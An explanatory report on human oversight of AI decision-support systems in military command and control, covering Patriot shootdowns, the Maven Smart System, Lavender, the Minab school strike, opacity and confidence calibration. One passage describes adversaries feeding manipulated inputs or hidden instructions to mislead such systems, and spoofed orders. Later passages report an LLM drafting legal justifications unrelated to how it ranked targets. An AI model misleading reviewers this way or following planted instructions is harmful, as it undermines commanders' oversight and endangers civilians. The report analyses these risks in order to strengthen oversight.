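# Human oversight of AI decision support in military command and control: escalation risk, opacity and spoofed orders

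## Command, decision support and human control: the basic ideas

Command and control is the authority to direct armed forces, together with the people, procedures and networks through which commanders exercise it. A lawful order passes down a chain of command, the line of people between the authority that issues it and the unit that carries it out. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) at several points along that line. Much of it is in AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS), software that turns data into assessments or recommendations that a person may accept or reject. The American Maven Smart System is one example.

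Human oversight of decision support software depends on the reviewer, the officer or analyst who accepts, rejects or changes its recommendations. Critics doubt that reviewers have as much control as this arrangement suggests. They point to opacity, meaning that the reviewer cannot find out why a system made a recommendation or what it left out. They also fear that advice produced at machine speed could escalate a crisis before anyone has thought it through, and that a forged order or false data could pass unnoticed through a largely automated chain of command.

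Commanders want AI decision support mainly because their staffs receive more data than they can read in the time they have. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds the interest strongest at the operational level of war, where commanders must combine a lot of information quickly to make life-and-death decisions. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's memo *AI Decision Support Systems* is mostly a warning, but it also describes the technology as a "resource multiplier" that speeds up targeting and can confer a decisive advantage against a strong opponent. Fewer analysts could do the same work.

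The humanitarian argument for AI-DSS is that they may help to avoid or reduce civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts this, provided engineers design them well and forces use them properly, but it insists that the people who use a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law of war. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give a hypothetical example in which a target is about to move and an analyst asks for options that use only the forces already in place. The system offers a munition with a larger blast radius and recalculates the expected civilian harm, so that the commander and the legal adviser can weigh the target's escape against the added danger. The benefit depends on the estimate of civilian harm being right.

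### From sensor report to order

In an invented case, an air-defence headquarters guards an airbase beside a port city. At night, a radar picks up an object 90 kilometres away, flying low towards the base at 300 metres a second. The headquarters has five minutes before it arrives. There are six steps between the first report and a missile launch.

| Step | What happens in the headquarters | Where AI can enter |
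|---|---|---|
| Sensor report | Radar returns form a track, a running record of one object's position, speed and heading | Software separates the object from background clutter and classifies it |
| Assessment | Staff compare the track with flight plans, identification signals and intelligence | Software combines the sources and labels the track "probable cruise missile", with a confidence figure |
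| Recommendation | The duty commander receives ranked options: fire from the northern battery, send a fighter to look, keep watching | Software generates and ranks the options; a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, may draft the assessment or plan in ordinary language |
| Approval | The duty commander accepts, rejects or changes the recommendation | The decision stays with a person, but software selects what appears on the screen |
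| Order | A message goes to the battery, whose crew must authenticate it: check that it comes from its claimed sender and that nobody has altered it | Software drafts, routes and checks the message |
| Execution | The battery fires; the crew may still be able to abort the missile in flight | Software picks the launcher and the moment, and guides the missile |

Real air defence runs in much the same order. Hawley (2017) worked for more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist on Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system. In his account in *Patriot Wars*, the radar detects and classifies the object, while people supply outside information and context. That human contribution is easy to undervalue. Software can forecast fairly well where the object will be in two minutes, because physical laws govern its flight. Whether somebody means to attack the base is a question about human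 behaviour, and CSET warns that nobody has accurate models or directly observed data for such predictions. A screen may nonetheless show both answers in the same way, each with a percentage beside it.

### Advice, weapons and the software in between

The ranking software in the headquarters is an AI decision support system (AI-DSS). It gives advice, and someone must act on that advice before anything is launched. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), essentially defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The definition includes weapons that an operator can override, as long as they can fire without further input from the operator.

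Software that passes on or carries out orders sits between the advice and the weapon. It may contain no AI, and people tend to forget about it. Hawley's account of an incident in the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows why it matters. After a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado, commanders left their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, because they wanted a second look before anything fired. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant them to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher engages, so the batteries' configuration turned his order into an order to fire. The first available launcher fired at the false track, and the interceptor locked on to a US Navy F-18 instead and destroyed it.

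The borders between these kinds of software are blurred. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* notes that the same type of program can support a targeting decision in one place and control a weapon in another. Yet the rules treat the two uses very differently. The Department of Defense excludes systems that are not weapon systems from its directive, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways complain that it therefore does not cover software that only recommends targets. Newer products fit the scheme even less well. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* finds no clear place among the Pentagon's categories for what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan, test and execute actions in several steps. Somebody in the invented headquarters could even create a system that behaves like an autonomous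 weapon without anyone having bought one, by linking the ranking software to the message software and the message software to a launcher, then letting high-confidence recommendations through without approval.

### In the loop and on the loop

A person in the loop must approve each action, while a person on the loop supervises and can intervene. The practical difference is what happens if the person does nothing or hesitates too long. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the system will not fire unless the operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it will fire unless the operator stops it.

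Policy as well as engineering determines which arrangement a force uses. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Its maker, Anduril, has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator in practice still makes the final decision on whether to engage. A change of policy could reverse that without any change to the drone.

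American doctrine may be moving in that direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes revised targeting principles that the Pentagon approved in April but has not released. They refer to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate actions now. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements can both be true, since the first concerns the future and the second the present, and since a person can approve an action that software initiated.

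Being in the loop guarantees the commander a say at only one moment, and earlier steps may have settled most of the outcome by then. Suppose the recommendation software in the headquarters uses an hour-old readiness list that shows no fighter available. It drops the option of sending one to look and offers two ways of firing, and the commander picks one. Formally, a human has made the decision, but the outdated list removed the only option that would have let a pilot look at the object. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe this kind of narrowing when they argue that AI-DSS structure the choice before the human enters it. Annett and Giordano (2026) write in *Losing the Loop* that it has already occurred in early intelligence and surveillance use, though they offer no measurements.

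Human staffs have always narrowed the options for their commanders too. But a commander can ask a staff officer why there is no fighter on the list, and the officer can check. Software allows that exchange only if somebody has built it in.

Habit and poor training can further weaken the operator's role. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air-defence systems and found that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision as machines took over more tasks. They also closely examined four systems that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. Because they chose those four for their failures, the study is good evidence of how control breaks down, but not of how often it does. Hawley reaches a similar view from inside the US Army. He writes that its requirement of "positive human control" was never clearly defined, and that officials would consider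 it met by little more than "a warm body" at the control station. In his judgement, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever mode it is set to.

### What real oversight requires

Human control is better judged by whether the reviewer has authority, information, time and the means to intervene than by the position of the switch. Authority is the power to refuse. A duty commander who must justify every refusal in writing, but no approval, has less of it in practice than on the organisation chart. The reviewer also needs to know what the system recommends, on what evidence and with what omissions, and ideally should have information the system lacks, such as from a telephone call to the port's air-traffic controllers. There must be enough time to use that information before the moment to act has passed. The means to intervene are controls that change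 or stop the action, such as a working link to the battery, an abort command or a way to ask for other options. Patriot's automatic mode was weak on this last point because it gave operators few of what Hawley calls "decision leverage points" at which they could influence an engagement under way.

These conditions give practical form to meaningful human control, the demand that a person be able to determine a use of force and not merely approve it. Other authors list different conditions. Bode and Watts ask that people understand how the system works, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's targeting decisions and abort. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which is not specifically about the military, requires causal power, epistemic access (knowing enough about the system and the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power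 corresponds roughly to authority and means, and epistemic access to information. Self-control and intentions depend more on the person than on the post, and a headquarters cannot take them for granted. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help after the 2003 shootdowns described his crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

The conditions can also conflict. After the F-18 incident, the US Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to engage, even in self-defence, and required specific permission for every shot. This gave the decision to people with a wider view, but getting permission took time that a crew facing a ballistic missile often does not have. Hawley concludes that the restriction effectively removed Patriot from combat.

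Some writers think the test locates human control in the wrong place. An essay on the defence commentary site War on the Rocks argues that people can exercise judgement when they develop, test or decide to field a system, and need not press a button at the last stage, so long as someone is responsible when things go wrong. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* treats design and live monitoring as complementary, but rejects the idea that an operator under extreme time pressure, with no more information than the system has, can reliably catch its individual errors.

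That is a fair objection to relying on the last person in the line, but it does not show that earlier control is dependable. Hawley described the dangers of automatic operation in a 1992 paper, and operational tests before 2003 produced some of the same kinds of incident. The Army did not act on either. Control in design works only for problems that designers foresee and institutions agree to fix.

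### How oversight fails in the invented case

The duty commander's screen reads "probable cruise missile, 87 per cent" and recommends firing. The figure may be based on a clear radar signature, or only on the absence of a flight plan. If the display does not show which, the commander cannot judge the recommendation on its merits, even with authority, two minutes and an abort button, and can only trust or distrust the system as a whole. People sometimes rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias) and sometimes reject it more often than its accuracy warrants (algorithm aversion).

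Suppose forming and assessing the track takes the first of the five minutes of flight. The order needs half a minute to reach the battery, and the interceptor must launch at least a minute and a half before the object arrives, which leaves the commander two minutes to decide. A ballistic missile at 1,500 metres a second would cover the same 90 kilometres in one minute, leaving no time for a decision. Faster software could give the reviewer more time by shortening the assessment, but not if the force uses the time saved to shoot sooner. According to NDTV, the revised American doctrine presents a shorter path from sensor to shooter and a higher tempo as results of using AI.

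A hasty decision to fire can have consequences beyond the single engagement. If the object was a neighbouring state's patrol aircraft and the neighbour responds by striking the battery, the result is inadvertent escalation, an unintended increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict caused by deliberate acts.

A commander with plenty of time and a legible display can still be misled if the track itself is false. In 2003 interference produced a false track by accident. An adversary could try to produce one on purpose through manipulated input, which is false data or hidden instructions that lead a system to a wrong recommendation. The commander may then issue a genuine order based on that recommendation. Deception can also enter later in the chain of command through a spoofed order, a forged or altered command that appears to come from a legitimate authority. The battery crew then receives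 an instruction to fire while the duty commander is still deciding or has already refused. Good authentication should stop the forged message at the battery, but it does not protect against the false track, because the order that follows from it is genuine.

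## How military AI turns data into a recommended action

The duty commander in the invented headquarters sees a label, a percentage and a few options. Software and staff have already made many smaller decisions about which reports to keep, which belong together and what they mean. The Maven Smart System, which the US government owns and the software company Palantir develops, does this work on a large scale, and American officials have said a lot about it publicly.

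Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work started Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone surveillance video. Google was the first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir then turned the project into a full command-and-control platform, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. US forces used it during the Kabul airlift in 2021 and to supply target coordinates to Ukraine in 2022. NATO acquired a version in March 2025.

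In March 2026 Work's successor Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. Such a programme has its own line in the Pentagon's multi-year budget plan, which gives it steadier funding than an experiment. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said Maven had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 in September, according to Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Tom's Hardware reported only "more than 20,000 active users" in March, which may be an older or stricter count. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, including the reserves, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

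Many of these people are not involved in choosing targets. The Marines file their situation reports through a Maven application, and ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* describes newer uses in logistics, force readiness and budgeting. Stanley heads the Pentagon's AI office, which the department renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to Newsroom America.

### From raw data to an order

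Suppose the object in the invented case was a cruise missile, and the headquarters now wants to find the launcher that fired it. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes targeting as a cycle in which staff designate, identify, analyse, track, vet and approve targets, and notes that armed forces could use decision support at every stage. The table divides the work into eight steps. In practice, the order of the steps and the job titles of the people who check vary.

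| Step | Input | Output | Typical error | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals, written reports | Records with a time, a place and a source | A feed is missing, late or out of date | Data engineers and the agency that supplies the feed |
| Fuse | Records from several sources | One entry for each object or site | Two objects become one, or an old label outlives newer evidence | Intelligence analyst |
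| Detect and classify | Images and signals | A marked object with a label and a confidence figure | A lorry gets the label "launcher", or a launcher gets no label | Image analyst |
| Nominate and rank | Labelled objects, the commander's aims, no-strike lists | An ordered list of proposed targets | A civilian site appears as a military one | Targeting officer, legal adviser, civilian-harm specialist |
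| Pair weapons with targets | The target list, with the position and stocks of friendly forces | A proposed weapon for each target | Stock figures are old, or the estimate of blast damage is wrong | Weapons specialist and legal adviser |
| Draft courses of action | Targets, pairings, orders and intelligence reports | A few alternative plans | A plan contains an unsupported fact or omits a sensible option | Planning staff |
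| Obtain approval | The plan and the evidence for it | Approval, refusal or a changed plan | The approver confirms a plan without examining it | Commander, with legal advice |
| Send onward | The approved plan | Orders to units and a record of the decision | The order carries wrong coordinates or an outdated version | Receiving unit |

Maven takes in data from more than 150 sources, according to Palantir's public demonstrations. Each feed arrives in its own format, and software converts it into records that other programs can use. Pentagon staff used to do much of this work by moving between separate programs. Stanley says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" of those programs.

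Fusion software then compares positions, times and descriptions to estimate whether two records concern the same thing. For example, a radar trace that leads back to a wood at 02.10 and a photograph of a vehicle in that wood at 02.25 may well concern the same launcher. Software that merges records too readily can attribute a passing lorry's movements to the launcher, while software that is too cautious can show one launcher as two on the map. Fusion can also make evidence seem stronger than it is. If an intercepted call led to a written report and the report led to a database entry, all three records rest on a single observation, but an analyst may mistake them for three independent sources.

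Computer vision software detects objects in images. Engineers train it on pictures in which people have labelled the objects, and Maven's designers used millions of such pictures. The software gives each part of a new image a score and marks an object when the score passes a threshold. Yellow boxes on the Maven display mark potential targets, and blue outlines show friendly forces and no-strike zones.

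A lower threshold marks more launchers but also more lorries. Suppose the search area holds 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are launchers. The software finds 18 of the launchers and wrongly marks 1 per cent of the other 9,980 vehicles, which is about 100. The analyst then has about 118 yellow boxes. Even with that low error rate, about five out of six boxes are wrong, because launchers are so rare.

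So the image analyst's check matters a great deal. In MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*, Rear Admiral Michael Baker described how this works at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government. Computer vision first helps the analyst decide which images to open, and the analyst then works out what they mean. This is a sensible use of scarce people, but it protects much better against false alarms than against misses. If the software fails to mark two launchers in an image, an analyst may never open it. The agency also feeds the analysts' observations back into its AI systems, which should improve them as long as the analysts are right.

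A label such as "launcher" classifies an object. Nominating that object as a target also implies that attacking it would serve the mission and be lawful, which a photograph alone cannot establish. Ranking software might score each candidate by its military value, the confidence of the label and how soon it is likely to move. Somebody has to set the weight of each factor. If they weight movement heavily, a lorry about to drive off would outrank an ammunition depot that will still be there next week.

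Pairing weapons with targets is closer to ordinary scheduling. Maven includes an "AI Asset Tasking Recommender", which proposes a weapons platform and a munition for each target. The best choice for one target may be a poor choice for the whole list, because two targets may need the same aircraft. A computer can compare thousands of combinations much faster than a planner can. Some of the arithmetic is old and easy to check. Nadibaidze and colleagues mention programs that calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed by a fixed formula, which always gives the same answer for the same input. A weapons specialist can redo that calculation by hand, but not the calculation of a computer-vision model.

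After approval, software can send the coordinates straight to the unit. Nobody has to retype them, which prevents typing errors but also removes a chance for a clerk to notice that the target is a hospital.

### What language models add

Much military information is text, such as intelligence reports, translated intercepts, orders and supply messages. Terrill cites officials who say that Maven processes about 6 million pages of it a day, but does not report how much of this an LLM reads. An LLM lets an officer ask questions about this material in ordinary language. A planner in the invented headquarters could ask which units have reported launchers within 40 kilometres this week, then request three ways to stop this one before dawn, and have a draft within a minute.

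LLMs also introduce their own kind of error. They generate likely text based on their training data and input, and that text may include a unit that nobody reported or omit a condition on which the whole plan depends. Invented sentences can be as fluent as accurate ones, so staff must check a draft by tracing each statement back to a record, which is practical only if the software supplies the references.

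American forces already have such models on classified networks. Palantir's platform brought Anthropic's Claude models into Maven, with accreditation for classified work, before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses. In March 2026 analysts estimated that removing Claude from those networks could take up to 18 months, Tom's Hardware reported. The Pentagon also offers models from OpenAI, xAI and Google through GenAI.mil, its general AI portal. Staff access to these models doesn't show that they help select targets. There is very little public information about which tasks an LLM performed in any particular operation.

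Agents, the multi-step software behind "agentic warfare", would change the process more than chat does. An agent, usually built around an LLM, might search the intelligence database, call the pairing tool and draft the plan. The planner may then see only the finished plan, and lose the chance to spot mistakes between steps that comes with requesting each intermediate product. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, June 2026) reports on one such tool and on continuing worries about how to govern it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy includes a project called Agent Network, intended for the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

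### How far to trust the figures for Maven

The best-known figures for Maven come from people who run it, use it or sell it.

| Claim | Who made it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| More than 150 data sources | Palantir, in public demonstrations | How many a given headquarters receives, and how current they are |
| 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour | Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the NGA, at a Palantir conference in March 2026 | How many were correct, and how many anyone used |
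| About 20 people match the output of a 2,000-person cell in the 2003 Iraq war | Press reports about the Army's 18th Airborne Corps | Whether the smaller cell checked its targets as well |
| Over 2,000 targets in Iran identified and bombed with Maven in 96 hours | Defense Department officials | Which part of the work Maven did |
| 13,000 targets struck in 38 days with Maven's help | Cameron Stanley | How many of the strikes hit what planners intended |

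None of the articles reporting these figures mentions an independent check. The user count is probably easy to get right, though, and a large saving in staff is plausible because reading and sorting are the jobs that software speeds up most. But the figures measure output. A cell of 20 that produces as many targets as a cell of 2,000 has matched it only if the targets are equally good, and the Pentagon has published no comparable figures on target quality.

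If Whitworth's figure of 1,000 recommendations an hour is anywhere near right, producing recommendations was not what limited the campaign. The 13,000 strikes in 38 days average about 340 a day, which Maven could propose in some 20 minutes at that rate. Checking and approving the recommendations, and finding aircraft and munitions, presumably took far longer. If the 20-person cell divided up 1,000 recommendations an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per recommendation, with no breaks. This is only an illustration, since the claims about the hourly rate and the cell's size may describe different settings.

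Tom's Hardware cites one outside figure, from a January 2026 analysis by the think tank CSIS, which put "error propagation" in AI-assisted targeting at 25 per cent under variable conditions. Tom's Hardware does not say what the 25 per cent is a percentage of, so the figure is of little use. An official evaluation would be better, but the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, found that Hegseth had halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office, which should supply one.

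Whitworth also announced that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, with no human involved in producing or distributing it. It is unclear whether this started on time. In Baker's 16 June description of the NGA's work, an analyst still interpreted the images, but a separate automatic product could also exist. If it does, it would not get the image analyst's check listed in the table, and the officer who receives it may be the first person to look at it.

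### Israel, Ukraine, China and Russia

Two Israeli systems, Gospel and Lavender, cover a narrower part of the process than Maven. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) describes Gospel as combining data from drones, satellites and sensors to inform rapid targeting decisions, and Lavender as helping to identify combatants by analysing patterns of behaviour. Gospel mainly proposes buildings and Lavender people. Proposals about people are much harder to review, because an analyst can recognise a launcher in a picture but cannot see whether someone belongs to an armed group. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that some systems predict membership, or even a person's seniority, from their network contacts, but a doctor, a cousin or a landlord may have the same contacts as a fighter.

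In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine +972 that reviewers had at times spent about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had marked, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. He relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict who was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

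These accounts conflict over what Lavender does, but less directly over the 20-second reviews. The military cited its rules, while the officers described what they said happened in practice, and reviewers could follow a rule requiring independent examination and still hurry. But six anonymous officers can't establish how common hurried reviews were across the army. Trabucco and Larsen can't either, since they interviewed Danish and American experts, not Israeli reviewers. Logs of how long each approval took would be better evidence than either side's statement.

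Ukraine's Delta resembles the first half of Maven's process. It is a shared digital map that shows Ukrainian units the enemy positions reported by drones, sensors, satellites and people on the ground. Volunteers began it, and the defence ministry later took it over. The ministry says recognition software called Avengers identifies Russian vehicles in the video that passes through the system. The typical mistakes on such a map are duplicate entries and outdated positions, which its users are often well placed to correct because some of them can see the same ground. Trabucco and Larsen add that AI platforms in Ukraine produce targeting suggestions and forecasts of supply needs.

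Much less is publicly known about China's military AI. According to Tom's Hardware, CSET reviewed thousands of the Chinese military's procurement requests and found some for AI decision-support systems and for AI to counter US naval forces. These requests are good evidence of what officers want, but they do not show that a supplier delivered the systems or that a headquarters relies on them.

According to a CSIS analysis cited by Tom's Hardware, Russia struck about 300 targets per day in Ukraine with unmanned systems, and two AI platforms, Platform-GNS and Avtomat, receive data from the fighting. The figure counts drone strikes, and human pilots may have found most of those targets on a video screen without any recommendation from software.

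### The Iran campaign and the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school is included in the number of targets struck, which is one reason not to use that number to measure success.

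A UN-backed fact-finding mission has since found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It reached the same conclusion about a strike in Lamerd the same day, which killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The report is not binding, and the White House dismissed it. According to press accounts, the mission assessed the legality of the attacks and did not attribute any role to AI.

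The claim about AI comes from the Pentagon's own inquiry, which it has not published. Bloomberg interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials who knew of the matter. Other outlets have repeated Bloomberg's account many times, but their articles don't independently confirm it. Officials said the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that in mid-October 2026 officials told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers meant to withhold the report at least until after the November midterm elections, while the Pentagon maintained that the investigation was still going on. Both houses of Congress had draft provisions to force the report's release.

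According to these officials, the problem began long before anyone used Maven. The site had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound, and the main American targeting database listed it as part of the compound. Commercial satellite images showed a wall between the school and the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and painted play areas in 2018. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the targeting database. Staff reviewed the building again in later years but did not change the main entry. The New York Times had earlier found that targeting officials used satellite imagery about seven years old.

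In the table's terms, this was a failure to ingest and fuse, because an existing correction never reached the record that planners used. The checks at the nomination step should have caught the error, but no one from the teams that work to reduce civilian harm reviewed the site after the Pentagon had cut their numbers. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that work on target lists took minutes with Maven, compared with hours for staff in earlier conflicts. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

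The inquiry reportedly criticized how people used AI. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag old or contradictory intelligence, but it did not. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the quality of the data, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself.

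No published official finding establishes that AI contributed to the deaths at Minab. The leaked account, if accurate, supports only the claim that staff believed the software had made a check that it had not made, and so had less reason to make it themselves. It is hard to judge how much difference this made. Planners with paper files and the same database would also have found a Revolutionary Guards facility at that address. With hours instead of minutes, one of them might have asked for a newer photograph. But time was short partly because commanders had ordered a very large opening assault. They could have ordered one without Maven, though probably not against so many targets with so few staff.

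After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the functions had already found some anomalies. Such a check might have detected the school in a recent satellite image, but it could not have used the analyst's 2019 note unless someone had first connected Maven to the system that held it.

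## What commanders cannot see in an AI recommendation

The Central Command staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence were wrong about what the software had done before a recommendation reached them. Any reviewer would find this hard to discover, for four main reasons: nobody wrote the rules inside a learned model, the processing chain may have discarded the alternatives, a written explanation need not reflect how the model reached its answer, and the armed force or the vendor may keep the relevant facts secret. A remedy for one of these problems often does nothing for another, so it matters which one applies.

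### Where the opacity comes from

A learned image recogniser contains no rule that anyone wrote, unlike the fixed formula for an aircraft's range. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights until most of the labels are correct. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, call a system opaque in practice if people could understand it but lack the time or skill, and opaque in principle if nobody could, including its developers. They think nearly all systems trained on large datasets are both. Retraining makes the practical problem worse, because a new version may arrive before anyone has finished reviewing the old one.

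*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports an example of this kind of opacity from a US Air Force test that Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021. An experimental recogniser had worked well on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. On data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right only about 25 per cent of the time. Its learned rules evidently depended on the original conditions, but no one had written this down where a reviewer could read it.

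A processing chain can hide things even if every step is simple. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026), a War on the Rocks essay, gives an example from a training exercise. Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, played on the enemy side, which used AI to watch a hotel's surveillance feeds. A member of the other team slipped out of a side exit with their head lowered and in a simple disguise. The system kept the footage but ranked that feed below better matches from elsewhere, so analysts did not notice the departure until another sensor suggested it. An analyst then rewound the footage and found the person by spotting an uneven walk.

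Information can also be missing because databases are not connected. At least two American intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. A reviewer who sees only its contents cannot tell that a better record exists elsewhere.

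LLMs are hard to oversee because they can produce reasons so easily. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) relayed reports that Claude, running inside Maven, ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. If so, a legal adviser could receive a well-argued case for a strike even though that argument played no part in ranking the target.

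Secrecy is a human decision and in theory the easiest cause of opacity to reverse. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that in one US Air Force planning experiment, 97 per cent of the courses of action from one company's tool were "viable and tactically valid", but the Air Force did not identify the companies. An officer who later receives one of these tools may not know whether it is the one that did well. Similarly, if a contractor raises the detection threshold overnight, fewer yellow boxes appear in the morning, and an analyst unaware of the change may conclude that the enemy has moved. The good reasons for hiding thresholds from an adversary don't apply to a reviewer with the right clearance.

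### The triage trap

Talbert's essay describes what happens when software decides which options reach a commander. For example, aircraft have a few minutes of fuel left and the screen highlights one building. The commander can approve or refuse it, but cannot compare it with the other candidates because the software has removed them. Refusing is a poor substitute for comparing, since the commander doesn't know whether any of them was better.

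A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the system recommends, whereas in the triage trap the system never shows the other targets. A reviewer who trusted every recommendation exactly as much as it deserved would be free of automation bias but still would not see the missing targets. Training people to be sceptical therefore helps with automation bias, but fixing the triage trap requires changing what the software must display. Talbert does not count the 2003 Patriot shootdowns as a case of the trap, because the crews had contrary evidence in front of them and gave it too little weight.

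The essay's illustrations, including the hotel exercise and the disputed accounts of Lavender, cannot show how common the trap is. The trap is also easy to overstate. In the earlier search for launchers, the software was supposed to drop nearly all of the 10,000 vehicles. The harm comes from the two launchers it missed and the lack of any prompt to go back and look.

A longer list may not solve this either. If the ten best targets all come from the same outdated database, a commander can compare them carefully and still miss the most useful option, which is to wait for a newer photograph. The software needs to offer different kinds of action, such as waiting or sending someone to look, as well as more targets.

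### What "90 per cent certain" is worth

AI recommendations often come with a confidence figure. Commanders can use it to judge how far to trust a recommendation only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its recommendations turn out right as often as the figures indicate. Suppose a headquarters checks 200 recommendations labelled 90 per cent certain and finds that 140 were right. The system's accuracy on these was 70 per cent, and it made 60 mistakes when a commander relying on the label would have expected about 20.

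Even the corrected figure may be wrong for the case at hand. The same 200 recommendations might divide like this:

| Terrain | Labelled 90% certain | Right | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open desert | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Towns | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| Both | 200 | 140 | 70% |

The label slightly understates how often the recommendations are right in the desert, but they are wrong more often than right in towns, where a mistake is most likely to kill civilians.

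Engineers commonly measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group predictions with similar confidence figures, find the gap between stated confidence and actual success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. For the 200 recommendations as a single group, the error is 0.20. A system that is right 70 per cent of the time and prints "70 per cent" beside every recommendation has an error of zero, but its figures don't help the commander tell good recommendations from bad.

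Calibration measured in a test holds for the conditions of the test, and an enemy can change them. Suppose 100 objects in the test area had a certain radar signature, 90 launchers and 10 lorries. The software correctly learned to give any object with that signature a 90 per cent chance of being a launcher. After the first strikes, the enemy withdraws 80 launchers and leaves the lorries. Now only 10 of the 20 remaining objects with the signature are launchers, or 50 per cent, but the software still displays 90 per cent because each object looks as it did before. This happens without any attempt to fool the software, and deliberate deception can make it worse.

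The Air Force recogniser was right about 25 per cent of the time, but it gave its answers 90 per cent confidence. Simpson blamed the training data. Better data would help, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle are much harder to collect than pictures of pedestrians.

Better statistical methods reduce the problem but do not remove it. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that its mathematical guarantee fails when the data shift between calibration and testing. When the researchers changed the language of the questions, their method still had a calibration error of 0.08, against 0.14 for the models' raw probabilities. *CALIBER* (2026) reports similar gains on unfamiliar question sets, but some miscalibration remained. Neither study tested what happens when someone deliberately tries to make the confidence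 figures wrong, as an enemy would.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that LLMs were underconfident on easy tests and most overconfident on difficult ones. This is a problem for commanders, who presumably need most help with difficult questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that six open-weight models were up to 26 per cent more confident in their own answers than in identical answers attributed to a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's improved calibration by up to 26 per cent without retraining, so a planner who wants an LLM to rate its own draft should probably present the draft as someone else's.

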